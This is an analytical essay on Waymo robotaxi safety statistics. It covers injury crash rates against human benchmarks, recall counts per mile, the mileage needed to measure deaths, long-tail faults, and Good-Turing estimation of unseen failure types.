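Each row includes all the miles in the rows above it, so recent changes are hard to see. Subtracting the December figures from the June ones gives an approximate rate for the first half of 2026. This assumes that Waymo did not revise its earlier crashes or human benchmarks in between. The table compares injury crashes per million miles in the four cities that both editions cover:

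| City | Waymo to December 2025 | Waymo, January–June 2026 | Humans to December 2025 | Humans, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 | 7.47 | 5.30 |
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 1.98 | 1.86 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 3.34 | 3.16 |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.28 |

Waymo's injury crash rate fell in every city, and by about 18% overall. But the benchmark rate for human drivers on the same mix of streets also fell, by about 16%. Most of that drop was in San Francisco, probably because Waymo drove more of its miles in calmer parts of the Bay Area. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in both periods.

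Crashes with airbag deployments moved in the other direction, rising from about 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles in these cities. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The injury calculation uses 122 older crashes and 54 newer ones, too few to detect a change of less than about a quarter.

The rise from 92% to 95% for serious injuries may also overstate Waymo's improvement. It means that human drivers would have 19 times as many serious crashes as Waymo instead of 13 times. Both editions count three confirmed serious crashes, so Waymo recorded none in about 100 million additional miles. But if its cars had kept their earlier crash rate, they would have had about a 17% chance of going that long without one. Missing police reports could also hide a recent crash.

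The published data don't show whether higher speeds raised the rate. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the company writes that it still has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The 95% and 82% reductions therefore don't apply to the freeways where its cars drove into closed lanes. The published comparisons also don't separate software versions or the fifth and sixth generations of the hardware. Waymo says that dividing the miles would make the estimates less precise. That reason is weaker now than it was when Waymo had seven million miles.

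Changes in measurement also make it hard to compare crash rates over longer periods. In October 2024, Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity and weighting human crash rates by location. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, and Waymo then dropped its comparison for crashes of any severity.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to track incident rates across several companies over a longer period, from December 2020 to November 2024. It finds 1.67 reported AI incidents per million autonomous miles and a slight downward trend that could easily be due to chance. However, neither the rate nor the trend is reliable, because the paper divides incidents from several states by miles driven only in California.

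Together, these figures are evidence against a steep rise in injury crashes per mile on city streets. Waymo expanded from a few areas to five metropolitan regions while keeping its injury crash rate on those streets below that of human drivers. The figures do not show whether a particular update, new sensors or the move to freeways made its cars less safe.

### Eight recalls, seven problems

In June 2026, The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reported six Waymo recalls, involving a towed truck, poles, gates and chains, school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction. Waymo filed two more on 19 November, for a total of eight.

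Press counts of the recalls can differ for several reasons. An article from June correctly lists only six. The eight filings cover seven problems, because one of the November filings again concerns closed freeway lanes. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) specifically describes only one of the four recalls before the flood recall. Engadget reported a recall query that NHTSA opened in November, but that query examines an existing repair and is not a ninth recall.

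The table compares the filings with Waymo's driverless miles:

| Period | Recalls filed | Approximate miles | Recalls per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2024 | 2 | 50 million | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 2 | 120 million | 1.7 |
| January–June 2026 | 2 | 100 million | 2.0 |

If the cars kept adding miles at the same pace after June, the two November recalls bring the rate for the rest of the period to about 2.6. Recalls show no sign of growing exponentially with mileage, but two per period are too few to reveal a modest trend, and some filings come long after the first collisions.

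More miles should produce more recalls even if the software never changes, because more driving exposes more of the faults already there. A rise in recalls would therefore not show that the cars were getting worse. Recalls might also fall only because the company or NHTSA had become less willing to call a problem a safety defect.

### Violations without crashes, and a crash without a misreading

*Data*, an Arizona news article on Waymo's safety figures, found no incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix in NHTSA's crash data, despite the six freeway entries there in April 2026. The cars hit nothing, so there was no crash to report. Likewise, the injury rate doesn't count a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anybody.

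Some of these violations are harmless only by luck. If a car passing a stopped school bus had a one-in-5,000 chance of hitting a child, there would still be a 99% chance that 50 such violations would hurt no one. That clean record would be almost no evidence that passing stopped school buses is safe. In Infobae's article, Philip Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

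Crash rates also include collisions that were not caused by the system misreading a scene. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, the child ran into the road from behind a tall parked vehicle, and the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. NHTSA opened an investigation, so Waymo's account should not be treated as final.

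A calculation with made-up distances shows how this can happen. Suppose a child appears 6 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 miles per hour. The car starts braking 0.3 seconds later and slows by 7 metres per second every second. It hits the child at about 5 miles per hour, even though the software recognised the child and responded correctly. A driver who took a full second to react would hit the child before braking at all.

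However, the same car would have stopped in time at 15 miles per hour. If the Santa Monica car made a mistake, it may have been driving too fast past parked vehicles outside a school before any child was visible. That would be a planning error, which better object recognition would not have corrected. In the statistics, the collision counts the same as one in which a car mistakes a child for a plastic bag.

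### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are too rare for quick comparisons. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, worked out the necessary mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had this rate, *r*, their chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be about:

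e^(−rn)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, we need a death-free distance so long that cars with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = 2.996 / r ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to this, but its record includes at least one death. The Arizona article describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and another car then hit and killed the rider. These comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this death counts even if the Waymo car did nothing wrong. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million.

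The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis in a few cities, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. Comparing more frequent outcomes takes far less driving. At the human rate of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about 14 million miles without one would be enough for a significant comparison.

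All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. Waymo's fleet drives about 100 million miles in six months, so it would have to run the same software for about 16 months to cover 275 million. The company updates its software much more often than that. Miles from an older version are still useful if the new version is similar, but there is no formula for how much they should count.

### The long tail

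A fleet with a low crash rate can still have thousands of undiscovered faults. Koopman explains in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that driving includes a long tail of situations that are each very rare but together are not, and that fixing them one at a time may make little difference.

Two fleets can have the same failure rate even if one has far more kinds of fault. For example, a hypothetical Fleet A has ten kinds of fault and meets the conditions that trigger each one once per million miles. Fleet B has 10,000 kinds and meets the conditions for each once per billion miles. Both fleets fail once per 100,000 miles.

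After 10 million miles, each fleet has failed about 100 times. Each of Fleet A's ten faults has caused about ten failures, so the engineers almost certainly know them all. If their repairs work, almost no failures remain. Nearly all of Fleet B's failures have different causes. Repairing those faults removes about 100 of the 10,000, or 1%, and the fleet still fails about once per 101,000 miles.

If engineers repair every fault the first time it appears, the share of the original failure rate that remains after *m* miles is e^(−λm), where *λ* is how often each fault appears per mile:

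| Miles driven | Failures remaining, Fleet A | Failures remaining, Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | Less than 0.01% | 99% |
| 100 million | Practically none | 90% |
| 1 billion | Practically none | 37% |

Fleet B's engineers would be doing everything right, but most of their work would not show up in the crash statistics for years. A long tail slows improvement without raising the failure rate. The rate rises only if the fleet moves into harder conditions or an update adds faults faster than repairs remove them.

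The example assumes that each repair fixes one kind of fault. With a learned model, new training examples may fix several similar faults at once, including some that no car has encountered. If each repair in Fleet B removed ten kinds of fault, the repairs from 10 million miles of driving would eliminate about 10% of the failures. Retraining can also create faults, as Waymo's new predictions did at school buses, so the benefit of a repair has to be measured.

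Waymo's recalls mostly concern things its cars encounter often, such as gates, school buses and roadworks, which suggests that at least some of its faults resemble Fleet A's. But recurring faults are easier to recognise and issue recalls for than isolated ones, so the recall list would contain many of them even if most failures happened in rare situations.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Failures that engineers have already recorded can help them estimate how many are still to come. The method is called Good-Turing estimation, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who developed it from their wartime code-breaking. It uses the number of kinds seen exactly once, *N₁*, and the total number of failures, *N*:

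share of future failures that will be of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / N

In Fleet B, about 99 kinds of failure were seen only once among 100 failures, so about 99% of its next failures should be of a new kind. Every kind of failure in Fleet A has almost certainly occurred several times, so *N₁* is zero and we estimate that no important kinds remain unseen. If a fleet between these extremes had 40 kinds seen once among 100 failures, we should expect 40% of its future failures to be of a new kind.

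The formula works because faults seen once are, on average, a good guide to faults not seen at all. Over *m* miles, a fault with rate *λ* has a probability of e^(−λm) of never appearing and λm × e^(−λm) of appearing exactly once. Adding up over all the faults gives:

expected N₁ = m × Σ λ e^(−λm)

The sum on the right is the expected failure rate of all the unseen faults together. Dividing *N₁* by the miles driven therefore estimates that rate, even if nobody knows how many kinds of fault exist. For the fleet with 40 kinds seen once in 10 million miles, the estimate is four failures per million miles. The fleet would still fail that often if engineers perfectly repaired every fault they had seen.

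The estimate assumes that the cars keep driving in similar conditions with similar software, since a move to freeways could introduce faults that city driving would never reveal. It also assumes that failures are independent, so seven cars that enter the same closed lane on one day should probably count as one event. Finally, engineers must notice every failure and leave the faults in place while they count. If they repair each fault after it first appears, it can't appear again, and *N₁* will overstate the unseen share.

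They also have to decide which failures are of the same kind, and this choice can change the estimate a lot. The 58 incidents behind Waymo's recalls include 24 entries into closed freeway lanes, 16 collisions with gates or chains, 12 school-bus citations, two collisions with a towed pickup, two cars caught in high water in San Antonio, one collision with a pole and one after an officer's hand signal. If each of these seven problems counts as one kind, two incidents are of a kind seen only once, and the estimated unseen share is about 3%. If every collision with a gate or chain had a different cause, *N₁* would be 18 and the estimate would rise to 31%.

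Neither figure is a serious estimate for Waymo's fleet. Recalls leave out isolated failures that nobody judged to be a safety defect, and including those would raise *N₁*. The method also treats all failures alike, so a small unseen share could still include the most dangerous fault. A useful estimate would need the company's logs of crashes and harmless errors, sorted by cause and software version.
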